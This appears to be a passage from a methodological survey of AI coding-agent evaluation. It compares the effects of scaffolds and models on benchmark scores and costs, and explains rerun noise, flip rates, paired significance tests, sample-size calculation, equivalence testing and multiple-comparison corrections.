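Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This choice suits a thesis about comparable models, but it also keeps the model effect small, while the scaffolds were designed to differ. The ratio of 7.8 therefore depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared, and a buyer can't use it to judge whether a new model or a new scaffold would help more.

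The minimal scaffold was also deliberately bare. Excluding it lowers the average variance across scaffolds to 9.02, raises the average variance across models to 2.69 and reduces the ratio between them from 7.8 to 3.3. Every run was limited to 50 steps, and in the logs, runs with the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

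Even the full scaffold may have lowered the models' scores. In Liu and Han's experiments, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used mini-SWE-agent to solve 333 of 490 tasks (68%) from the same benchmark. That is more than any of the nine combinations in the grid, although the sets of tasks differ. mini-SWE-agent is also very simple, so a lack of features alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. The 50-step limit and the cap of 4,096 tokens per response may have contributed.

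The grid's ranking reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. A reversal occurs when two models swap ranks between two scaffolds. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine possible reversals, and six occurred. But if the models were equally good and their order in each scaffold was random, we would expect 4.5.

Three of the six reversals also depend on gaps of half a point, which is one task in 200 attempts. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by the same margin in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first run, so that run alone has only three reversals. In the most convincing reversal, GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved scaffold and led it by 5 in the full one.

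The two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point, which is unusually close for 100 tasks. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten reruns of one system on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Both runs in the grid used the same 100 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how the results would change with other tasks.

Yao and colleagues ran a larger grid of ten models in seven finished scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records or repairing software. Their scores give partial credit for completed parts of a task. The next table splits the variance of their published averages for three selections of models, to show how much the choice of models matters. They ran each combination only once, so the interaction between model and scaffold includes noise.

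| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise | Average variance across scaffolds ÷ across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models used through commercial APIs | 31% | 28% | 41% | 0.96 |
| Those eight and Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 11% | 17% | 0.32 |
| All ten, including Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 11% | 38% | 0.55 |

The eight commercial models meet the thesis's condition of similar ability, with averages from 65.8 to 70.7. For them, scaffolds and models matter about equally. This fits the thesis's cautious claim that variance across scaffolds is often comparable to or larger than variance across models, but it doesn't fit a ratio near 7.8. Adding one weaker model more than doubles the models' share.

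### Finished scaffolds on coding tasks

Studies that compare finished coding scaffolds mostly find small differences in pass rate.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Gaps between scaffolds with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 | 3 | 45 | Up to 14 points |
| Liu and Han, other tasks | 4 | 3 | 445 | Up to 9 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 0 to 8 points |
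| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 per model | 80 | 1.25 points for each model |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 | 0.2 to 7.5 points |

Liu and Han found that on the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code scored an average of 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode across seven models. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, so these results are good evidence that a bigger scaffold doesn't automatically solve more tasks.

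The averages hide some larger effects in opposite directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, partly because of the output cap described earlier. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That 14-point lead shrank to less than 2 points on the larger set. A real difference between scaffolds on one model and set of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

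Vats and Golev ran their two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, all three scaffolds solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, the open-source agent Goose solved 38% and the other two solved 46%. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points instead of 8. Either way, 50 tasks are too few to rule out a gap of that size where the paper reports none.

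*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks, which avoid the problem of published fixes in training data. It compared vendors' own scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the difference (vendor scaffold minus deepagents) run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. These intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good.

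Splitting the tasks by type shows why the difference for Claude was so small. On 61 repairs in existing repositories, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind, and on 19 programming-contest problems it was 23.7 points ahead. Apart from rounding, the two effects combine into the overall difference:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

With a different mix of tasks, either scaffold could have clearly outperformed the other. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and calls it exploratory. The 80 tasks also aren't a random sample, because they include all 24 tasks in a larger set on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had disagreed.

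The largest set of tasks comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), in which Dan, Da and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. They then ran three open-weight models in the coding agents mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The table gives pass rates on the 642 remaining tasks, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
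|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The gaps for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are small partly because the benchmark has become easy for them. When a model solves 97% of the tasks in one scaffold, another scaffold can add at most 3 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, the spread is 2 points for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 for Inkling. That set is small, and the researchers selected its tasks because several models had failed them. Still, these results suggest that the full benchmark understates how much scaffolds can affect performance on difficult tasks.

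Dan and colleagues also split the variance in individual passes and failures. The scaffold explains only 0.29% of it and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%, compared with 2.65% for the model and 31.7% for the task. The rest is unexplained. These figures can't be compared directly with the 88% in the grid of Zhang and colleagues, which is based on average scores. If one scaffold solves 45% of tasks and another 55%, the 10-point gap explains only 1% of the variance in individual outcomes (0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01). Without the task and the unexplained part, the shares in this study are 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the interaction. The model still matters much more, partly because Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models.

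Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, gives a similar result. According to Liu and Han, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of models because more of them were tested. If scores followed a normal distribution, twelve scores would span about 1.4 times as much as five on average. Correcting for this reduces the ratio of the spans from 3.4 to about 2.4. Most results came from single runs, so noise may account for some of the 4.9 points.

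### Tasks other than coding

Differences between scaffolds can be larger outside coding, although the evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. For example, Gemma4-26B answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. There were only 23 of these questions, so the gap is about six questions.

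The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced any answer than in how accurate they were on the questions they all answered. A scaffold can therefore lower the score without making the model reason worse.

Web research may also be sensitive to the scaffold. Starace compared scaffolds on GAIA in a 2026 study with a preregistered analysis. Wang and colleagues cite gaps of up to 28 points from that study, and Liu and Han note that Starace found a significant interaction between scaffold and model.

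Specialised tools can help too. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for analysing spatial biology data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13.6 points higher in an agent called Latch than in Claude Code, and 23.3 points higher than in a slightly modified version of a basic coding scaffold. This result is useful to a laboratory choosing an agent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the scaffold's control flow from those of its tools and prompts.

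But scaffolds don't always differ much on non-coding tasks. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of their three scaffolds on 400 spreadsheet tasks and could rule out differences of more than 2 points between scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can cost very different amounts. In Liu and Han's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 3.2 times as much in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next, without a detectable gain in pass rate. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

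Most of the difference comes from three quantities. The preamble, which contains the system prompt and tool definitions, goes out with every model call. The scaffold also resends the conversation history, which grows as the agent works. Finally, the number of steps determines how often the scaffold sends both. If the first prompt has F tokens, the history grows by g tokens per step and the agent takes n steps, then

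total input ≈ n × F + g × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The next table applies the formula to measurements by Liu and Han. The calculation ignores compaction, rounds the step count for GLM-5.3-Flash to 100, and assumes that the first prompt is the same size for both models.

| Model | Scaffold | Steps | First prompt | Growth per step | Estimated input |
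|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 100 | 17,134 | 937 | 6.4 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 100 | 1,382 | 648 | 3.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 104 | 17,134 | 1,308 | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 141 | 1,382 | 1,037 | 10.4 million |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two scaffolds take about the same number of steps, so Claude Code's larger preamble and faster-growing history nearly double the input. Its history grows faster partly because it seems to keep the model's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent takes 37 more steps, and resending the history at each extra step adds more input than its small preamble saves.

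Token counts don't translate directly into cost, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charges 28.7% of the normal price for cached input, and DeepSeek charges 3.3%. A scaffold that keeps rewriting its history may lose this discount. That might explain why the improved scaffold of Zhang and colleagues used 28% fewer tokens than the minimal one with Kimi K2.6 but cost 25% more.

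A higher cost can also mean that an agent is stuck. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Yao and colleagues found that an agent called Nanobot averaged 38.5 requests per task, compared with 10.7 for OpenClaw. Nanobot cost almost three times as much but fully completed 24.8% of the tasks, while OpenClaw fully completed 31.0%.

The largest reported gap in token use is probably misleading. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But Goose's reported total with Qwen 3.6 Plus averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low to include the full prompt sent each turn. In the much larger study by Yao and colleagues, OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, which could explain most of the 40-fold gap.

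Arjmandi's study contained an error of this kind, which a later version corrects. Some scaffolds include cached tokens in the input total and others list them separately. The neutral scaffold's totals already included them, but the original analysis added them again. It recorded an input of 1,000 tokens, 950 of which involved the cache, as 1,950. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. Some Claude runs left no usage record, so the true ratio for Claude could be from about 0.7 to 2.3.

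Careful studies can reach opposite conclusions about cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code was the most expensive of the three scaffolds tested by Liu and Han but the cheapest of the seven tested by Yao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues used much shorter tasks, which took Claude Code about 13 requests each. But their token count works out to about 7,700 per request, less than half of what Liu and Han measured for the preamble alone. The two teams must have configured Claude Code or counted its tokens differently. Evaluators should check a sample of recorded token counts against the provider's bill before publishing a cost ratio.

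### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues added context management, retries and checks to a bare scaffold, while most of the studies with small effects compared mature products that already have whatever their developers found necessary. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, too, basic context management produced large gains mainly when the agent had a small context window. Once two scaffolds both avoid the failures these features prevent, their other differences may matter much less.

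Some large gaps reflect how well a model fits a scaffold's tools. In Yao and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no dedicated tool for reading text files, so most models used its shell instead. In 261 runs the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, almost always to read a file. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can explain at most about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other cases the model worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the required files.

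Without such mismatches, the gaps are much smaller. For the other nine models, scores differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst of the seven scaffolds. Nanobot came last with six of the ten models. Without it, the spread is only about 3 to 5 points for seven of the ten. When a study reports the gap between the best and worst scaffold, one poor scaffold can therefore make that gap large, and the gap tends to grow as researchers test more scaffolds.

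Adapters are another source of error. Liu and Han argue that adapters account for part of a 27.4-point spread among five scaffolds in Zheng and colleagues' study.

Noise can also turn a small difference into an apparent effect. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. Most studies here ran each combination once, so readers can't tell which of their small gaps would reappear in a second run.

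The gap between scaffolds also depends on how a benchmark counts success. With GLM-5.3, the average partial-credit score in *Harness-Bench* varied by 8.5 points between scaffolds, but the share of tasks completed in full varied by 13.5 points, from 22.3% with Codex to 35.8% with OpenCode. A scaffold that often leaves one small part of a task unfinished loses much more when every part is required than it does under partial credit.

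The most relevant evidence for comparing reasoning methods comes from finished scaffolds that all work properly with the model. The gap between such scaffolds is often below 5 points, so a method that wins by 15 points probably has some advantage beyond the scaffold. But some pairings show gaps of 8 to 14 points, and which scaffold scores higher depends on the model. An evaluator therefore can't correct a confounded comparison by subtracting a fixed number of points for the scaffold.

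### Stronger models and their vendors' scaffolds

Vendors can train a model on runs from their own scaffold, so the model may do best there. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Yao and colleagues cite AgencyBench, a benchmark on which commercial models did better in their vendors' own systems.

Vendor scaffolds have a much smaller advantage in recent results for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from Claude Code in the example from SWE-bench Pro, but Claude Opus 4.8 had no detectable overall gain from Anthropic's scaffold in Arjmandi's study. With Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found that Claude Code led by about 2 points on 391 tasks and had no lead on the 45 hardest. The tasks and the competing scaffolds changed along with the models, so these results don't establish that stronger models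 need their vendor's scaffold less.

The newer results also leave less room for improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 4.9% of the 391 tasks in Claude Code and 6.9% in mini-SWE-agent. This 2-point difference would mean about 29% fewer failures in Claude Code if it were real, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Harness-Bench* allows a cleaner comparison because it tests three OpenAI models of different strengths on the same tasks. The table compares each model's score in OpenAI's Codex with its average score in the other six scaffolds.

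| Model | Codex | Average of the other six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8 | 70.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66.8 | 67.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.3 | 67.5 | −0.2 |

None of the models does better in Codex than in the other scaffolds on average, so there is no vendor advantage that could disappear for the strongest model. Relative to the other scaffolds, Sol, the strongest model, does slightly worse in Codex than Luna does, but the difference is less than a point and comes from single runs, so it means very little.

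The evidence is somewhat better for the broader claim that stronger models depend less on any scaffold. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Part of this correlation may come from the calculation itself, since a very low score with one scaffold both lowers a model's average and increases its spread. The pattern is also weaker when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models, but the share of tasks it fully completed still varied by 9.1 points between scaffolds.

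A direct test would run weaker and stronger models from several vendors in their vendors' scaffolds and in neutral ones, on tasks that even the strongest models often fail. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to doubt that a vendor's scaffold gives a strong model a large advantage. A comparison whose conclusion depends on whether it does should still include both kinds of scaffold.

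## Reruns, sample sizes and error bars

An agent that solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks today may solve 52% tomorrow with the same model, method, scaffold and tasks. A new reasoning method that scores 2 points higher than an old one may therefore be no better. A rerun, which repeats a run with nothing changed, is the simplest way to see how much the score varies by chance. A claimed gain is believable only if it is larger than the differences between reruns.

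### Why an unchanged agent gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies the behaviour of external services and the design of the scoring function as two other sources of randomness in agent evaluations.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always take the most likely token, which should remove sampling randomness. Outputs can still vary between runs because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely.

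Agents magnify such differences because every token becomes part of the input for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django bug at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to "search for" a class, and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

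Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures each, and ran each of the 12 setups ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Here are five of the setups:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean pass rate | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4 |
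| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0 |

Across all 12 setups, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Any two runs of the same agent usually differ by less. At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they differ by 1.7 points on average and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty.

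Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the noise, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness that reruns would average out into fixed differences between questions.

These figures can differ for other models and tasks. The models in this study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and a model that almost always passes or fails has less room to vary. Liu and Han report that three runs of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hardest tasks. Noise can also be larger. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between reruns accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts at three tasks.

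### Flip rates

The total score hides much of the variation between runs, because tasks that go from fail to pass offset tasks that go from pass to fail. The flip rate is the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other. Liu and Han calculated it for pairs of runs on the 45 hardest tasks.

| What changed between the two runs | Median flip rate | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 22 |
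| The scaffold | 13% | 21 |
| The model | 26% | 70 |

On the larger set of 445 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the flip rate was 6% to 8% for a rerun and 7% to 8% for a change of scaffold.

The flip rate also predicts how far scores will move. If an agent solves task i with probability p_i, two independent runs disagree on that task with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). The flip rate f is the average of this quantity over n tasks, and the difference between two runs' pass rates has a standard deviation of

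√(f / n)

With f = 13% and 45 tasks, that is 5.4 points, or about two and a half tasks. With f = 7% and 445 tasks, it is 1.3 points.

One scaffold can be better than another even if switching between them flips no more tasks than a rerun does, because the flip rate doesn't measure direction. Suppose a rerun flips 13 tasks in 100, seven one way and six the other. A change of scaffold might also flip 13, but with 11 in favour of the new scaffold and two against, which puts it 9 points ahead.

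Small improvements spread over many tasks barely affect the flip rate at all. Let q_i be the probability of solving task i in the second scaffold. A change of scaffold then flips more tasks than the average rerun by

mean of (p_i − q_i)²

If the second scaffold raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points on every task, the flip rate rises by only 0.05², or a quarter of a percentage point. To find out which scaffold is better, an evaluator therefore has to test the average difference directly.

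Two scaffolds could also have equal averages but be reliably better at different tasks. Liu and Han looked for this in the two Qwen models by checking whether the same scaffold did better on the same tasks in both runs. In 12 cases, only one scaffold of a pair solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about the split that chance alone would produce.

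In comparisons of the two models in the same scaffold, the same model was ahead both times in 10 of 15 cases. This suggests a real difference in what the models can do, but it isn't statistically significant either. The test is a useful check on claims about what a scaffold is good at, but 12 cases are too few to rule out real specialities. For a significant result, at least 10 of the 12 would have had to go the same way.

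### The paired test, step by step

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the same ones are usually easy for both, so comparing the systems task by task removes much of the noise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. The pass rates were 47.9% and 62.4%, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.0 and 3.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give their difference a standard error of 4.5 points, while taking the difference on each task first gives 1.2 points.

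For one run of each system, the usual method is McNemar's exact test:

1. Run both systems on the same tasks.
2. Count b, the tasks that only the first system solved, and c, the tasks that only the second solved. Ignore the tasks on which they agree.
3. Assume that the systems have the same chance of solving each task. Every disagreement is then equally likely to favour either system, like the toss of a coin.
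4. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved three that Claude Code failed. If each of these 14 tasks were equally likely to favor either scaffold, the probability that 11 or more would favor Claude Code is 470/16,384, or 0.029. Doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.057, so Claude Code's 2-point lead is just short of significance at the 5% level. The calculation excludes the 377 tasks that both scaffolds solved or both failed.

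By the same arithmetic, 45 tasks are too few. At a flip rate of 13%, two runs disagree on about six of them. If all six favour the same system, it leads by 13 points, but the result is barely significant, with p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. If they split five to one, p is 0.22.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Liu and Han calculated it for systems that disagree on 14% of tasks. With 45 tasks, the test detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. With the larger set, it detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Even if every disagreement favoured the same system, the power with 45 tasks would be 62%, because runs often produce fewer than six disagreements, too few for the test to detect a difference. This limit applies only when systems disagree on 14% of tasks. A scaffold that stopped the model from solving half the tasks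 would cause many more disagreements, and 45 tasks would be enough to detect it.

With several runs per system, the evaluator averages each task's results over the runs, then compares the averages task by task. Counting every run as a new set of tasks makes the standard error too small, as Milletarì and Kundu show with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for performance on tasks of that kind is 7.3 points.

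Related tasks cause a similar error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. Repair tasks from the same software project may be related in the same way.

### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

An evaluator should settle the sample size before the main experiment. The starting point is the smallest difference that would matter, δ. The next step is a pilot that runs the baseline twice and the new system once, to estimate how often the systems disagree. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree and each system runs once, the number of tasks needed is approximately

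n = 7.85 × d / δ²

This is a simplified version of Miller's formula. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%.

| Smallest difference to detect | Tasks needed if systems disagree on 14% | Tasks needed if systems disagree on 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 200 |
| 5 points | 440 | 820 |
| 3 points | 1,220 | 2,270 |
| 2 points | 2,750 | 5,100 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many tasks. Most agent benchmarks have no more than a few hundred tasks, so a single run of each system can't reliably detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

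Reruns can help when the tasks run out. Miller's full formula separates the two kinds of variation:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each system's results vary between reruns of the same task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. ω² measures how much the real difference between the systems varies from task to task. Reruns shrink only the σ terms, so the ω² term remains however many there are. ω² is roughly the flip rate between the two systems minus the average flip rate of their reruns.

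The next table applies the formula to 445 tasks, assuming that reruns flip 13% of them.

| Runs of each system | Detectable difference if systems disagree on 14% | Detectable difference if systems disagree on 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

In the middle column, the systems can solve nearly the same tasks, which resembles a change of scaffold in Liu and Han's data. Five runs then halve the smallest detectable difference. In the last column, the systems are good at different tasks, which resembles a change of model, and further reruns soon stop helping. A new reasoning method could resemble either case, so the pilot is worthwhile.

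For a fixed number of attempts, new tasks are never worse than reruns in this formula, because they reduce both kinds of variation. An evaluator who can get new tasks at the same price should therefore use them first. But a few reruns are still necessary to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues use a different formula, which has no ω² because it treats the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as fixed. They calculate that if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Their formula is correct for claims about scores on this benchmark, but a claim that a method is better at repairing software in general also has to account for the choice of tasks, as Miller's formula does. Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of attempts can correct for unrepresentative tasks.

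Generalizability theory extends this reasoning to other choices, such as the scaffold. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from agents, tasks and other conditions, and then to decide which of them to sample more. According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan's 2026 study of this kind found that overall differences between agents explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the match between agent and task explained 7% to 23%. When agents differ mainly in which tasks they can solve, adding tasks will help more than adding reruns.

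Running more tasks can't make up for testing too few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of model–scaffold pairs scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the models themselves, which are meant to hold in other scaffolds too, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. The study is about models, but the same logic applies to reasoning methods. To show that a method helps in most scaffolds, an evaluation needs more scaffolds, even if that means fewer tasks in each.

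### "No significant difference" and "within 5 points"

A test with few tasks will usually find no significant difference, even if there is one. To show that two systems are about equally good, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, the result rules out a larger difference in either direction. The interval is usually 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

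These four results from Liu and Han on the larger set show the possible outcomes with a margin of 5 points. Each difference is the first scaffold's pass rate minus the second's.

| Scaffolds and model | Difference | 90% interval | What the interval supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 | Within 5 points, and possibly equal |
| mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.4 | Within 5 points, and probably not equal |
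| Claude Code and OpenCode, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +2.9 | −0.3 to +6.1 | Neither equality nor a gap above 5 points ruled out |
| mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B | +9.2 | +6.1 to +12.3 | A gap above 5 points |

Researchers misreport the third result most often. Its interval includes zero, so they could truthfully report no significant difference, but OpenCode might still be 6 points worse.

The margin has to suit the claim, since a 5-point margin can't rule out the scaffold as the explanation for a 3-point gain. Researchers should also choose the margin before seeing the results. Liu and Han tightened theirs from 10 points to 5 after running the larger set, because 5 points was about the smallest difference they could detect with it. This made equivalence harder to show, so it is less worrying than loosening the margin would have been.

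### Many comparisons and subgroups

Comparing three scaffolds in pairs on each of seven models gives 21 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the p-value was 0.057 for Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent and 0.092 for Claude Code against OpenCode. The third comparison, between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, showed almost no difference. The corrected values for the first two are 0.057 × 3 = 0.17 and 0.092 × 2 = 0.18.

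Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive across the tests. Arjmandi instead corrected seven declared tests with a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method is less strict and suits exploratory analysis, while Holm's is better for a paper's main claims.

Correcting p-values for multiple comparisons doesn't account for runs that the researchers never made. In Liu and Han's second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 3.4 points, a gap that did not appear in the first run. Its p-value was 0.008, or 0.024 after correction for the three pairs of scaffolds. A team that had made only the second run could have corrected its p-values properly and still reported an effect. With both runs combined, the corrected p-value is 0.16.

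A real difference of about 2 points could easily produce both results, so the two runs don't contradict each other. The effect is probably real but smaller than the second run's estimate. Such overestimates are common in small experiments, where only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. The first published estimate of a gain therefore tends to be too high.

Subgroups add comparisons that readers can't see. Arjmandi chose the split between repairs and contest problems after seeing the results, and the test of whether the scaffold's effect differs between the two gave p = 0.003. That would be convincing if no other split had been possible, but Arjmandi could also have divided the tasks by project, difficulty or length. With 20 such splits to choose from, the corrected p-value would be 20 × 0.003 = 0.06.

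Reports should also state any change to the sample size and the smallest difference the final study had a fair chance of detecting. Arjmandi's original plan could detect average differences of roughly 8 to 10 points. Cutting the runs per task from three to two raised that threshold to about 12, so the finished study could easily have missed a 10-point advantage.

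## Choosing baselines and giving each system equal effort

Enough reruns can establish that a new method beats its baseline, but the lead means little if the baseline was weak or badly configured. Evaluators need to choose a baseline that suits their question and work as hard on it as on the new method.

### Four kinds of baseline

A minimal shared scaffold is a small program in which every method runs. The usual choice for software repair is mini-SWE-agent, and Terminus 2 has a similar role on Terminal-Bench. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent as about 100 lines of code with no planning phase. With so little software around the model, a change in pass rate is easy to attribute to an added reasoning method. The same method may raise the pass rate less in a product that already plans and checks its work.

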